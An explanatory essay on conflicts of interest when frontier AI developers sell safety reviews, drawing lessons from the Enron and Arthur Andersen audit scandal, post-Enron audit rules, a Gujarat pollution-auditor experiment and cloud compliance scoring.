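# Conflicts of interest when frontier AI developers sell safety review to other companies

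## What developers sell as safety review, and when it creates a conflict of interest

Frontier AI developers, such as OpenAI (which makes ChatGPT), Anthropic (Claude) and Google (Gemini), train AI models at or near the highest level of capability. They sell access to these models to businesses and governments, which use them to build products such as a bank's customer-service assistant or a program that sorts benefit claims. Several of these developers also provide safety review, which here means any check of an AI system for harm or weakness that is sold or otherwise supplied. The bank can therefore be asking the company that sold it the model whether the model is safe to use.

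A customer has good reasons to ask a model's developer for a safety review, because the developer knows the model better than any outsider does and employs people who attack models for a living. But the developer also has a second interest in the result. A conflict of interest exists when a second interest gives a reviewer a reason to depart from an honest judgement, whether or not the reviewer does so. A judge who owns shares in one of the parties has a conflict of interest even if the ruling is flawless, and so does a developer that reviews its own customer, even if every finding is correct.

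More review is probably coming. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, argued in June 2026 that frontier models, like airplanes, should have to go through technical testing and auditing. Many of the people with the skills to do that work are employed by the developers.

### What a review consists of

An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do or how it behaves, such as a fixed set of virology problems that shows whether a model could help someone make a dangerous virus. Red-teaming means attacking a system to find its weaknesses before others do. For example, a tester might spend a week trying to talk the bank's assistant into revealing another customer's balance. Mandiant, Google's security-consulting business, sells red-teaming. Its consultants attack AI systems that customers already run, check whether the defences hold, and assess whether the customer's security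 staff notice. Mandiant also sells a broader security review, which covers the safeguards around training data and the applications a customer has built on a model.

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of frontier developers, distinguishes two kinds of outside assessment. In a confirmatory assessment, an outsider examines how a developer ran its own tests and whether the conclusions follow. In a robustness assessment, the outsider tests the same safety claim by different methods. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes both from the buyer's side. For GPT-5, outside groups brought their own tests of hacking ability and deception. For gpt-oss, a model that anyone can download and modify, OpenAI trained a version to be as dangerous as possible and asked outsiders to criticise the method. OpenAI's reason was that few organisations beyond the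 major labs could run such an experiment. This is a fair reason, but a reviewer who only checks a method learns little about the tests that the developer chose not to run.

Who does the review also matters. In first-party review the maker checks its own system, in second-party review the buyer checks what it is buying, and in third-party review the assessor is neither maker nor buyer. Rumman Chowdhury, then head of the evaluation group Humane Intelligence, criticised first-party review in a keynote: "companies write their own tests and they grade themselves" (reported in Stanford HAI, *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations*, 2024). *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for outside audits of frontier developers, similarly holds that a company's internal audit department is not independent enough to give credible assurance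 on its own, even when it is somewhat separate from the product teams.

When a developer reviews a customer's product that is built on the developer's own model, it is a first party for the model and an outsider for the code the customer wrote around it. If the product runs on a competitor's model, the developer is formally a third party but may not be independent, because it could profit from a bad result.

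### What developers offer today

Current offers fall into five types.

- Testing built into a platform: the customer attacks its own AI application with tools that come from the model's supplier, such as those of Promptfoo, a testing company that OpenAI bought.
- Security review of code: Anthropic and OpenAI, whose models write software for customers, also offer tools that search software for security holes.
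- Risk and ethics advice: Mandiant gives guidance on AI governance, and sells a package of such help specifically for Gemini Enterprise, Google's own AI product for businesses.
- Free test suites: Microsoft's AI red team developed PyRIT, an open-source red-teaming tool that anyone can use, as Stanford HAI reported.
- Tests of rivals' models: in 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic gave each other access to versions of their models with fewer safeguards, according to the news report *OpenAI co-founder calls for AI labs to safety-test rival models*.

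No frontier developer is publicly known to have charged a rival for a stand-alone safety audit, though such a deal could exist in private, since contracts for outside assessment are usually confidential. The known payments in that market go from developers to auditors. The Business Index's *AI Safety Auditing Is Becoming Big Business* (2026) names OpenAI and Anthropic as the auditors' customers. The closest things to a paid audit of a rival are the offers listed above and cases in which a developer buys all or part of a testing company that its competitors also use.

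### Independence and self-review

Independence is freedom from interests and pressures that could bend a judgement, both in fact and as an informed outsider would see it. An evaluator can be independent in fact without appearing so. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reported attacks on some third-party evaluators for their close ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and has long worried about AI. Even if those ties have not changed the findings, a reader who distrusts the movement will discount them.

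Conversely, a reviewer can look separate while the client has a say in the result. OpenAI offers to pay all its outside assessors and says that no payment depends on what they find. Its contracts also require assessors to get its written approval before they publish, which OpenAI says is needed to protect confidential information and check accuracy. Radar Digital's *OpenAI and Anthropic sought control over AI audits*, relaying a Reuters investigation of October 2026, reported that both companies had tried to control what independent auditors published, and that both defended this as protection of trade secrets. That defence is reasonable, but the same right of approval would also let a client remove an embarrassing result, and someone who reads only the published version cannot tell whether a cut protected a secret or hid a result.

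Self-review means judging work that one made, designed or advised on. It can distort a review even where no money is at stake, partly because people defend their own work and partly because they tend to miss the same things twice. Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026), in *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, give the second problem a mathematical form for cases where one AI system checks another. Suppose each system misses a certain kind of fault with probability *p*, and the correlation between their misses is *ρ*. The chance that both miss it is then

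*p*² + *ρp*(1 − *p*).

If each of the two systems misses 10% of faults and they err independently (*ρ* = 0), 1% of faults get past both. With a correlation of 0.5, 5.5% do. With perfect correlation, 10% do, and the second system adds nothing. Adding more reviewers of the same kind does not help much, because at a correlation of 0.5, no number of them is worth more than two independent reviewers.

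Two systems built on the same model are likely to have correlated misses, so a developer that checks a customer's product with the model inside it has this weakness even if its motives are good. It is harder to say how large the weakness is in practice. Ghanem and Al-Bander's worked cases use assumed rather than measured values for how much the systems share. A human tester who repeats the important checks by hand avoids the shared components, although some problems may still be hard for both humans and machines.

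Ghanem and Al-Bander also grade the reviewer's position, which is more useful than simply calling a reviewer independent or not. Self-review is at the bottom of their scale, followed by review by a second team in the same reporting line, then by a separate organisation that the reviewed company pays. At the top is a reviewer whom some other party appoints and pays and who has enforceable rights of access. They note that most third-party audits of algorithms today are one step below the top.

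### Capture, standard-setting power and lock-in

A conflict of interest is a reason to expect harm, but it does not show that harm has occurred. When developers provide safety review, three harms may follow, and they are easy to confuse.

Capture happens when a reviewer or rule-maker comes to serve the interests of those it should check. Brundage and colleagues describe an ordinary way this can happen without bribery. An evaluator needs a developer's goodwill to get access to the next model, so it feels pressure to soften its conclusions about the current one.

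Standard-setting power is the ability to decide which tests and thresholds apply to everyone else. Mandiant, for example, has offered to evaluate the security of customers' AI systems using Google's Secure AI Framework. Even if every finding in such a review is accurate, Google has still decided what counts as secure. On a larger scale, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported in September 2026 that the three companies planned to set up their own safety standards body, without government oversight.

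Lock-in occurs when switching suppliers is so difficult or expensive that a customer who would otherwise leave stays. For example, a hospital might keep two years of test results, risk reports and incident records in one developer's platform. If another developer released a better model, the hospital would have to redo most of that paperwork to switch, so it would stay. Some developments make switching models easier. *Google opens its cloud to rival OpenAI* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that Google Cloud began offering OpenAI's models to a limited group of customers in October 2026, with a single bill. Those customers can change models without changing clouds, though leaving Google's cloud is no easier than before.

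Any of these harms can occur without the others. An honest reviewer may apply a slanted standard. A customer may receive honest findings under a fair standard and still be unable to leave. A reviewer may also shade its findings for a client who can easily leave, often to keep that client's business. The remedies differ too. For example, changing who pays the reviewer would not help a hospital whose records are stuck in one company's format.

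### Four relationships between reviewer and reviewed

How a conflict pulls depends on whose product is under review.

A developer may review a customer's product that is built on the developer's own model. Google's security package for Gemini Enterprise, for example, ranges from governance advice to deliberate attacks on the system. Finding fault with the model itself would hurt model sales, so the developer has an incentive to be lenient.

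(b) The developer reviews a customer's product built on a rival's model. A bad result might win the developer a new customer, so it has an incentive to be harsh. In Mandiant's *Cloud Architecture and Security Assessment*, Google's consultants look for weaknesses in systems that customers run on Microsoft's and Amazon's clouds as well as on Google's. This involves rival clouds rather than rival models, but Google's commercial position is much the same. Google's cloud now carries OpenAI's models, so a customer could also build a product on one of them and hire Google's consultants to attack it. The incentive to be harsh would then be weaker, because Google has the cloud customer whichever model the product uses.

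(c) The developer reviews the rival's model itself. In a one-off test, the developer would probably be harsh here too. When each company tests the other, both may be lenient, because a harsh report invites a harsh one in return. The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other's AI*, from September 2026, is about a mutual arrangement of this kind.

(d) The developer advises a buyer on the risks of a product it is selling to that buyer. Sometimes the buyer should not use the product at all, but saying so would end the sale. The adviser can avoid the issue without saying anything false by answering a different question. Mandiant presents its Gemini Enterprise package as a way to accelerate a customer's AI projects. Advice on how to adopt a product safely may be excellent, but it doesn't address whether the customer should adopt it.

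### A worked example with invented figures

Suppose a customer pays $200,000 for a safety review and $5 million a year for a model, and a severe report creates a 10% chance that the customer will switch to another model supplier. These figures are invented. The review is a modest one, since Brundage and colleagues loosely estimate that even a basic audit of a frontier developer would cost $300,000 to $600,000. The reviewer might be the current model's supplier, a rival that would win the business if the customer switched, or an outside firm that sells no models.

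| Who reviews | What a severe report does to the reviewer's expected model revenue over one year |
|---|---|
| The developer whose model the customer uses | Loses $500,000 |
| A rival developer that would gain the customer | Gains $500,000 |
| An outside reviewer that sells no models | No change |

Being severe would lose the supplier of the current model, on average, two and a half times its $200,000 fee. Even a 4% chance of losing the customer is enough to cancel out the fee. The rival stands to gain as much from being severe as the supplier stands to lose. The outside reviewer risks only its $200,000 fee from this customer, and perhaps the same fee next year.

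The developer's conflict of interest is not always this serious. The developer has an incentive to be lenient only about faults in the model. If the fault is in the customer's code, the developer loses nothing by reporting it and may even gain more consulting work. A model fault that the developer can repair in a week is also little threat to the contract. The developer has most reason to play down a weakness in the model that it cannot easily fix.

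A developer that stays quiet about a serious flaw also risks losing business if the flaw is found out. Suppose the flaw, left alone, has a 5% chance of causing a public incident within the year, and that such an incident would cost the developer $20 million in business across all its customers. The expected loss is $1 million, twice the $500,000 the developer protects by staying quiet, so it is better off disclosing the flaw. If the chance of an incident is 1%, the expected loss falls to $200,000 and the developer is better off staying quiet. Self-interest is therefore a reasonably good incentive to disclose flaws that will probably come to light, but a poor one for flaws that rarely cause incidents or whose effects nobody would trace back to the model.

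The outside reviewer also faces pressure. Brundage and colleagues point out that even if an auditor's fee does not depend on the results, the auditor may still think that future work does. They want audit firms to avoid depending on any single client, and mention that other fields often set the limit at 10% or 15% of a firm's annual fees. Applying that limit here produces an odd result. An outside firm with total fees of $1 million would fail because it would get 20% of them from this one customer. A developer with revenue of $10 billion would pass easily because it would get only about 0.05% from the same customer, counting both the review and the model, even though it would have 26 times as much money at stake in the relationship.

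The test is reasonable, because a company of that size can afford to lose a $5 million customer and its board would hardly notice. But the sales team that manages the account would notice, so the conflict of interest depends largely on whether the people who write the review report to the people who sell the model. Brundage and colleagues also propose a strict boundary between audit work and everything else a firm sells, which addresses that problem more directly than any limit on revenue.

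## Accounting firms that audited and advised the same client

Accounting firms faced this conflict of interest decades before AI developers did. A publicly traded company must publish accounts, and an outside auditor must check them so that investors do not have to take the managers' word. But the company is also the auditor's customer. In the 1990s the big audit firms also sold these clients tax advice, computer systems and help with complicated deals. Companies' use of such non-audit services grew by 26% a year between 1993 and 1999, compared with 9% for audits, according to MIT Sloan Management Review's *The Effect of Nonaudit Fees on Accounting Practices*.

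### Enron and Arthur Andersen

Enron, a Houston energy company that traded contracts for gas and electricity, was the seventh-largest listed company in the United States when it went bankrupt in December 2001. Its auditor, Arthur Andersen, was then one of the world's five biggest accounting firms. Enron paid Andersen about $52 million in 2000, according to the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *The Role of the Board of Directors in Enron's Collapse* (2002). About $25 million was for the audit and $27 million for consulting. Consulting fees had first exceeded audit fees in 1999.

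Andersen also did Enron's internal auditing, the checking that a company normally does for itself. Enron called the whole arrangement "an integrated audit", and most of its directors liked it. Robert Jaedicke, a former accounting professor who chaired the board's audit committee, thought Enron gained a good deal from having Andersen there every day to help design its most complex transactions from the start.

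Some of those transactions contributed to Enron's collapse. Its chief financial officer, Andrew Fastow, ran private funds called LJM that did business with Enron, which gave him an interest on both sides of the deals. Enron also used entities called the Raptors to protect it against losses on its investments, but that protection depended heavily on the value of Enron's own shares. Andersen billed $5.7 million for advice on LJM and a similar partnership, and about $1.3 million for the Raptors, then audited the accounts in which those deals appeared.

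Andersen's staff knew that the accounting was risky. In February 1999 David Duncan, who led the Enron team, gave the audit committee a list of Enron's accounting practices, each with at least one risk rating of "H", for high. In the margin of his notes he wrote that "we are on board with all of these, but many push limits". He didn't ask Enron to change anything, and no director objected. Two years later, 14 senior Andersen partners met to decide whether to keep Enron as a client. They discussed Fastow's conflict of interest at length and decided to keep the client. They also estimated that Enron's fees could reach $100 million a year, according to Fox News (2015). The following month, at Enron's request, Andersen removed a senior partner, Carl Bass, from his role overseeing the Enron work. In April 2002 Enron said it would cut the stated value of its assets by $14 billion, citing possible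 accounting errors or irregularities.

This looks like capture, but it is harder to say how much of it the consulting caused. Andersen would have had a $25 million audit to lose even if it had sold no consulting. At a Senate hearing, Senator Susan Collins asked Jaedicke whether he had ever known an auditor to admit to being too close to management. He said no, and added, "They would not last very long if they did that." That would be true of any auditor whose client can dismiss it, whether or not it also sells consulting.

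Andersen would also have met the kind of fee limit that Brundage and colleagues mention, since Enron supplied well under 1% of its worldwide revenue of around $9 billion. Such a limit would not have reflected what Duncan, who ran the Enron account, had at stake.

Andersen (2002) argued that bad business decisions had destroyed Enron, that Enron's board had approved those decisions, and that Andersen had kept the audit committee fully informed. The Senate investigators partly agreed, finding that the board knew about much of the risky accounting and did nothing. But Jaedicke remembered that when the audit committee asked Andersen's people how they felt about the transactions, they usually said they were comfortable. Andersen had disclosed the risks without objecting to them, which avoided a dispute with its client.

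Enron's 25,000 employees lost their jobs and $2 billion in pension savings, and Andersen's collapse put another 28,000 people out of work, according to the Levin Center's *Congress and the Enron Scandal*. A jury convicted Andersen of obstructing justice in 2002, after its staff destroyed Enron documents, and the firm gave up its licences to audit. The Supreme Court later overturned the verdict, but according to The Washington Times' *Arthur Andersen*, the damage to the firm's reputation kept it from returning as a viable business.

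### Banning services and capping fees

In November 2000, before Enron collapsed, the US stock market regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), barred auditors from providing a few services to their clients, such as bookkeeping. It also made companies disclose what they paid their auditors for audits and for other work. Palmrose and colleagues, writing as former members of a panel on audit effectiveness, called the episode a failure of the regulatory process. They argued that the SEC was using the disclosures to suggest that large fees alone proved a lack of independence.

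After Enron, Congress went much further. On July 12, 2002 the Congressional Research Service (2002) still described it as an open question whether consulting had compromised Andersen. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act became law 18 days later. Section 201 bars a firm that audits a listed company from selling that company any of eight kinds of service:

- bookkeeping
- designing or installing financial computer systems
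- valuing assets
- actuarial work
- internal auditing
- management or recruitment
- broking, investment advice or investment banking
- legal and other expert work unrelated to the audit

Regulators can add to the list of banned services. An auditor may still sell a client any other service, including most tax advice, if the client's audit committee approves it beforehand.

Much of Section 201's list of banned services is meant to keep auditors from reviewing their own work. A firm that valued a client's factory last year will be reluctant to say this year that the value was wrong. Other services on the list would make the auditor its client's manager or advocate. The ban depends on the type of service, not the fee, so an auditor may earn more from permitted tax work than from the audit. Section 201 would have ended Andersen's internal auditing at Enron. The list does not mention advice on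 how to structure a deal, which Andersen gave on the Raptors, but the SEC's general rule that auditors may not audit their own work would probably have covered that advice.

Before the act, accountants' own professional institute wrote the US auditing standards. The act gave that job to a new body, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which also inspects and fines audit firms.

The European Union limits both the types of non-audit services that auditors may sell to their audit clients and how much they may earn from them. Regulation 537/2014, which took effect in 2016, applies to audits of listed companies, banks and insurers. Its list of banned services is longer than the American one and includes much tax work, although member states may allow some of it. It also includes services linked to a client's financing and capital structure, which are closer to what Andersen did for Enron.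 Fees for permitted services are capped at 70% of the average audit fee over the previous three years. If Enron had paid $25 million for its audit in each of those years, the cap would have been $17.5 million, and the $27 million in consulting fees would have exceeded it by $9.5 million even if every service had been permitted.

A cap on advisory fees alone would still let an auditor take a small job, such as designing one control system, and then have to judge its own work. A ban on such jobs would prevent this, but the auditor could still earn so much from other, harmless services that it would be unwilling to risk losing the client. Even with both rules, the client still pays for the audit.

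### Splitting the firm

British regulators tried to change incentives inside the firm. In 2019 the UK's competition authority complained that firms whose main business was something else were carrying out the country's biggest audits. It had in mind the Big Four: Deloitte, EY, KPMG and PwC. It proposed "operational separation", in which the audit practice stays within the firm and keeps the brand but has its own leadership and accounts. CPIA's *What is Operational Separation?* (2026), by a British audit think tank, sets out how this works:

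- A board with a majority of independent members oversees the audit practice.
- At least 75% of the practice's revenue must come from audit and closely related work.
- When auditors borrow a tax or valuation specialist from elsewhere in the firm, they pay a market price, and neither side may subsidise the other over the long run.
- Partners earn rewards for good audits and get nothing for passing sales to other parts of the firm.

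The 75% rule limits what the audit practice may do overall, unlike the EU's 70% cap, which limits what one auditor may earn from one client.

The pay rule comes closest to the strict boundary that Brundage and colleagues want between AI audits and a firm's other business. The firms found it hardest to decide which specialists belonged inside the audit practice and what to charge for the others. A frontier developer would probably find this even harder, because the people who know a model's weaknesses best are often the ones who built it.

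The UK's audit regulator, the Financial Reporting Council (FRC), announced in *Big Four audit firms conclude transition period of operational separation* (2024) that all four firms had finished the change. It described the scheme as one that "required" the firms to "voluntarily split" their practices, and reported notable improvements in audit quality since 2020. The firms and the independent members of their boards also spoke well of the change to CPIA, but they have reason to, since they made it or helped to oversee it. CPIA concedes that nobody can tell how much of the improvement came from separation, because tougher supervision, new quality standards and heavy investment arrived at about the same time. Some of the independent members also warned against overstating their own influence.

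Critics thought the plan was too timid from the start. Tax Research UK's *The Financial Reporting Council refuses to bite the bullet* (2020) said that demanding separation without splitting the firms made no sense. Even after separation, an audit partner still knows that colleagues in the same firm would like the client's business.

EY tried to split itself in two under "Project Everest", which would have moved its consulting business and much of its tax practice into a new company and left behind an audit-focused firm. EY's predecessor firm and PwC had both sold their consulting arms in the early 2000s and then built new ones. Carmine Di Sibio, EY's global chief executive, argued that a split would free both halves from conflict-of-interest restrictions, leaving the audit firm with fewer temptations and letting the consultants sell to companies that EY audited.

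EY gave up its plan to split its audit and consulting businesses in April 2023, after spending more than $100 million, according to CFO Dive. The plan was opposed by the US firm, which brought in about 40% of EY's $45 billion in revenue, according to Fox Business' *Ernst & Young halts breakup plan after revolt by US leaders*. The US firm's audit leaders objected to losing most of the tax partners, which they said would make audits worse and leave the audit firm financially weaker, as The Irish Times' *EY US to embark on €456m cost savings after scuppering break-up plan* (2023) reported. Financial conditions had also worsened since EY first raised the idea in 2021, when consulting was booming. By 2023 valuations had tumbled and borrowing cost more, according to The Irish Times' *EY scraps break-up plan after months of internal dissent* (2023). The split also required EY to divide legal liabilities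 and pension payments across 75 jurisdictions, as Consultancy.eu's *EY calls off global audit and consulting split* noted.

The tax dispute is the most relevant to AI. Auditors need tax specialists to check the tax figures in a client's accounts, and a firm that only audits may struggle to keep good ones. A company that only reviews AI systems could face the same difficulty, since developers can pay its best people more and give them newer models to work on. This is a real drawback of a full split. But the US partners who warned that quality would suffer also had their bonuses, their pensions and the size of their own firm at stake.

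Lock-in has been a milder problem in auditing than capture. Companies can change auditors, and EU law requires the companies it covers to do so after ten years, or after twenty if they put the work out to tender. But there are only four big firms. One may already be the company's auditor, and independence rules can exclude another because it sells the company services that an auditor may not provide. Companies have also complained to the British firms about the cost and disruption of hiring someone else for assurance work that would take their auditor over the fee cap.

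### Do consulting fees make audits worse?

Both sides have cited Enron, but it is a single case. Researchers have since studied thousands of companies to see whether those that pay their auditors for other services get easier audits.

In 2002, Richard Frankel, Marilyn Johnson and Karen Nelson published the best-known study to find a link. They examined fee disclosures, which the SEC had just made compulsory, from 3,074 non-financial companies that filed in the first half of 2001. MIT Sloan Management Review reports that more than 95% of these companies bought other services from their auditors, while the SEC had believed that about a quarter of audit clients did. Those services made up about half of what the average company paid its auditor.

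Frankel, Johnson and Nelson then looked for signs of earnings management, in which managers use the discretion that accounting rules allow to reach a profit target. A company about to miss analysts' forecasts by a cent a share can often make up the difference, for example by counting a sale a little early, if its auditor allows it. Companies that paid high non-audit fees were less likely to miss the forecast narrowly, and more likely to hit it exactly or beat it by a cent. A typical company's chance of hitting the forecast or beating it by a cent was 8% higher in the quarter of companies with the highest share of non-audit fees than in the quarter with the lowest. Companies that paid high non-audit fees also had larger discretionary accruals, the part of the gap between reported profit and actual cash that a statistical model cannot explain. A third test found no link between non-audit fees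 and narrowly beating the previous year's profit.

Ashbaugh, LaFond and Mayhew (2003) soon disputed this. They repeated the tests with an adjustment for each company's performance and got different results for accruals. They also found no significant link between fees and whether companies met forecasts. They concluded that the original findings depended on choices in the research design.

In *Do Non-Audit Service Fees Impair Auditor Independence?* (2002), DeFond, Raghunandan and Subramanyam tested whether fees were linked to an auditor's decision to issue a "going concern" opinion, a formal warning that the client may soon fail. Managers hate these warnings, so an auditor that had compromised its independence should issue fewer of them. They found no link between these opinions and non-audit fees, audit fees or total fees. They suggest that auditors fear lawsuits and damage to their reputation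 more than they fear losing a client.

Kinney, Palmrose and Scholz (2004), in *Auditor Independence, Non-Audit Services, and Restatements*, compared companies that had to correct their published accounts between 1995 and 2000 with similar companies that did not. *Study: Tax Work Doesn't Compromise Auditor Objectivity*, a news report on what seems to be an early version of the study, put the sample at 382 companies that restated and 443 that did not. The results did not support two of the bans Congress included in section 201, since fees for designing financial systems and for internal auditing had no significant positive link with restatements. Fees for unspecified services had some link, while companies that paid their auditor more for tax services restated less often. Palmrose, who had attacked the SEC's rule, held a professorship named after PricewaterhouseCoopers, which is a reason for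 other researchers to repeat the work but not to dismiss it.

The tax result is the best evidence for the profession's main defence, which is that auditors learn about a client by advising it. An accountant who has worked through a company's tax affairs knows where the odd transactions are and will be harder to fool during the audit. Nelson, whose study found harm, said her results could not rule out this kind of learning. But careful companies may both buy more tax advice and make fewer mistakes, which would also explain the tax result.

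The studies may disagree partly because they measure different failures. If an auditor stays quiet and the client then goes bankrupt, everyone finds out and creditors sue. If an auditor lets a client adjust its accounts to show an extra cent of profit, probably nobody will ever find out. An auditor worried about its reputation would therefore be strict about going-concern warnings and relaxed about small adjustments, which is roughly what Frankel and DeFond found between them. This is only a conjecture. Ashbaugh and colleagues cast doubt on the finding on small adjustments, and Geiger, Basioudis and DeLange found that Australian auditors with higher non-audit fees did issue fewer going-concern opinions. Enron is also a reason not to rely too much on reputation. The Andersen partners who met in February 2001 judged that they could manage the risk, and the loss of the firm's good name later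 destroyed it.

A finding of no link may also mean that the tests are too weak to detect one, as *Non-Audit Service Fees and Audit Quality* points out. Falaschetti, Brown and Orlando instead argue from their own results that requiring companies to disclose their fees achieved all that regulation could, so the later ban added nothing. Overall, this research provides only weak evidence that consulting fees corrupt the average audit. It is much less informative about extreme cases such as Enron, which are rare in any sample but cause most of the harm.

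### The pollution auditors of Gujarat

None of these researchers could randomly assign companies to buy consulting. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a randomized experiment, although on a different question. The Indian state of Gujarat requires certain factories to hire a private auditor, who measures their pollution three times a year and reports it to the state regulator. As in accounting, the factory chose and paid its auditor.

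The audit reports were close to worthless, even though the system had sensible rules. An audit firm could serve the same factory for at most three years in a row, and the regulator could strike off auditors who cheated. Factories paid an average of 24,000 rupees for an audit, while a proper one at a typical textile plant cost about 40,000, so some auditors were probably not taking the measurements at all. One common measure of water pollution averaged 191 milligrams per litre at plants that discharged without further treatment, against a legal limit of 30. Auditors tended to report readings just under the limit.

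The researchers took 473 factories around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat and assigned about half of them at random to a new system for two years. It had four parts:

- The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to do the work properly.
- Engineers from independent colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning.
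- In the second year, auditors whose readings came closest to the engineers' received 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter received 35,000.

Under the old system, 29% of audit readings falsely showed a factory to be within the limit. The new system cut these false reports by 80%. Of the 34 audit firms working in the second year, 15 had factories under both systems, and they reported more pollution where a central fund paid them than where the factory did. So the effect did not come from replacing dishonest auditors with honest ones. Average pollution from factories under the new system fell by 0.21 standard deviations, mostly at the dirtiest plants, which faced the heaviest penalties once the regulator could believe the reports.

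This is strong evidence that it matters who chooses and pays the reviewer, but it isn't evidence about cross-selling, because the researchers did not vary whether auditors sold the factories other services. An AI developer that sold no consulting could still have the problem that Duflo and colleagues studied if the companies it reviewed chose and paid it. Sarbanes-Oxley addresses part of this problem by having a committee of independent directors hire the auditor, but the client still pays. Clients are also still tempted to shop around. The American Accounting Association describes research on distressed US companies in which most tried to find a more lenient auditor, and those that did received fewer going-concern warnings.

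The experiment does not show which of the four parts produced the result, because the researchers tested them together. They think that some would fail alone. For example, if a central fund paid the auditor but the factory chose it, the factory could still look for a friendly one. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus helped. This evidence is weaker than the main result, however, because the researchers introduced the bonus for every assigned auditor at once.

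The repeat visits may be the hardest part of the Gujarat design to copy for AI. A second team can measure the same chimney ten days later and expect a similar number, and a regulator could likewise rerun a fixed evaluation of an AI model. Red-teaming is less repeatable. If a second tester finds a problem that the first missed, the first may have been lazy, lenient or unlucky, and the second test does not show which. Proposals to pay AI evaluators from a common pool borrow another part of the Gujarat design, but they would need some substitute for the repeat visits.

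### What changed in 2026

Audit rules were loosening, or about to loosen, when AI developers began to move into safety review. In January 2026 the British government abandoned its long-promised audit bill, which would have created a stronger regulator with a reserve power to break up audit firms completely. Without the bill, operational separation in the UK depends on the firms' agreement with the existing regulator, the Financial Reporting Council (FRC), which is redesigning how it supervises audits. An FRC director said in City AM's *Regulator unveils major overhaul to its audit supervision* that the current system, which dates from 2018, is less suited to present conditions.

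The SEC's chief accountant, Kurt Hohl, began reviewing the US auditor independence rules. The plan has three steps, according to the Center for Audit Quality's *AIA Conversation with SEC Leaders*: update the staff's guidance, align the oversight board's rules with the SEC's, and possibly reopen the SEC's own rules, with a proposal in 2027 at the earliest. Bloomberg Law's *Auditor Ethics Guidance Ready for a Refresh, SEC Official Says* (2026) reported that Hohl said the oversight board could simply withdraw its separate ethics rules. In June Hohl denied that the SEC was trying to weaken independence, according to Thomson Reuters' *SEC chief accountant Hohl dispels rumors of weakening auditor independence rules* (2026). Cohen Milstein, a law firm that represents investors, published a comment arguing that the rules should get stricter because the Big Four's consulting arms have grown so much.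 Any SEC revision would leave section 201 in place, because only Congress can repeal it.

A separate SEC proposal would leave most listed companies exempt from a check that Congress introduced after Enron, as Bloomberg Law's *SEC Proposes Scaling Back Auditor Testing of Fraud Safeguards* (2026) reported. Larger listed companies must currently hire an outside auditor to test their internal controls, the procedures meant to catch errors and fraud in the accounts. Managers have long complained about the cost of these tests. The proposal would raise the main size threshold from $700 million to $2 billion, according to King & Spalding's *SEC Proposes Reforms to Registered Offering Framework and Public Company Reporting Requirements* (2026). Managers at exempt companies would still have to report on their own controls, which is first-party review.

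### Accounting firms as AI reviewers

PwC's British firm launched an AI review service called Assurance for AI in 2025, and the other Big Four accounting firms sell similar services. The four firms have some advantages over a frontier developer. They do not make the leading models, they have decades of practice in gathering evidence and writing formal opinions, and they have worked under independence rules since long before there was demand for AI audits.

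Accounting firms also make money from AI developers' products. PwC agreed in 2024 to become the first reseller of ChatGPT Enterprise, OpenAI's product for businesses, and its largest customer. Deloitte announced in 2025 that it would make Anthropic's Claude available to more than 470,000 of its staff, and it helps clients adopt the model. Suppose PwC sells a bank ChatGPT Enterprise, helps install it, and then offers to review whether the bank is using it safely. A finding that the bank should stop using the product would cost PwC sales and reflect badly on its earlier advice. PwC's position would be close to Andersen's with the Raptors, although the sums at stake may be much smaller.

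Audit law covers this only in part. The bans and caps on non-audit services apply to the AI review only if PwC also audits the bank's accounts. The accounting profession's international ethics code requires independence for any formal assurance opinion, but it mainly addresses ties to the client, and the troublesome tie here is to OpenAI. An informal "readiness review" that ends in advice instead of an opinion would usually not be subject even to that requirement. CPIA reports that the British firms are already unsure how to treat reviews of companies' environmental reporting under the 75% rule, and AI assurance raises the same question.

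Audit law is much stricter when the developer is the audit client. US rules bar an auditor from direct business relationships with a company it audits, except as an ordinary customer. EY has long audited Alphabet, Google's parent company, so it could not resell Google's models the way PwC resells OpenAI's. No equivalent rule stops a firm from reselling a model and then reviewing how safely the firm's customers use it.

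## Cloud providers that score and sell their customers' compliance

US law bars auditors from selling certain services to the companies they audit, but no comparable rule stops a cloud provider from selling software to a hospital and then scoring how well the hospital protects its data. Cloud providers rent out computing power, storage and software over the internet. The three biggest are Amazon Web Services (AWS), Microsoft and Google. Many of their customers must obey privacy and security laws, and the providers sell tools to help them comply.

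### How a compliance score works

A cloud provider and its customer share the work of keeping data safe. The provider guards the buildings and maintains its own software, while the customer decides who may log in, which files to encrypt and how long to keep records. If a hospital lets every employee open every patient's file, the hospital is at fault, even though the files are stored on Microsoft's servers.

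Microsoft Purview Compliance Manager turns the customer's share of this work into a list of tasks. The customer starts from an assessment, which is a ready-made set of requirements from a law or standard. The tool matches each requirement to specific actions. For example, a law might say only that an organisation must protect personal data, and the matching action might be to encrypt stored files. Microsoft's *Describe use and benefits of compliance score* separates the actions that Microsoft carries out for the customer from those that the customer must manage. Customers earn points for the actions they complete, and Microsoft sets the values:

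| What the action does | Users cannot bypass it | It relies on users to follow a policy |
|---|---|---|
| Prevents a problem | 27 points | 9 points |
| Detects a problem | 3 points | 1 point |
| Limits the damage | 3 points | 1 point |

A central password policy is an action that users cannot bypass. A rule that employees must lock their computers relies on the employees.

The requirements come largely from outside bodies, such as the US standards agency NIST and the European Union, but Microsoft assigns the points. This gives Microsoft a little power to set standards, because a manager who has to show the board a rising score will probably do the 27-point tasks first.

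The score can also mislead. When an action covers several cloud subscriptions, Compliance Manager may average their scores regardless of size. Suppose a company has secured the only server in its first subscription and one of the 100 servers in its second. The subscriptions score 100% and 1%, so the action scores about 50%, although 99 of the 101 servers are unprotected. Microsoft warns customers not to treat the tool's recommendations as a guarantee of compliance.

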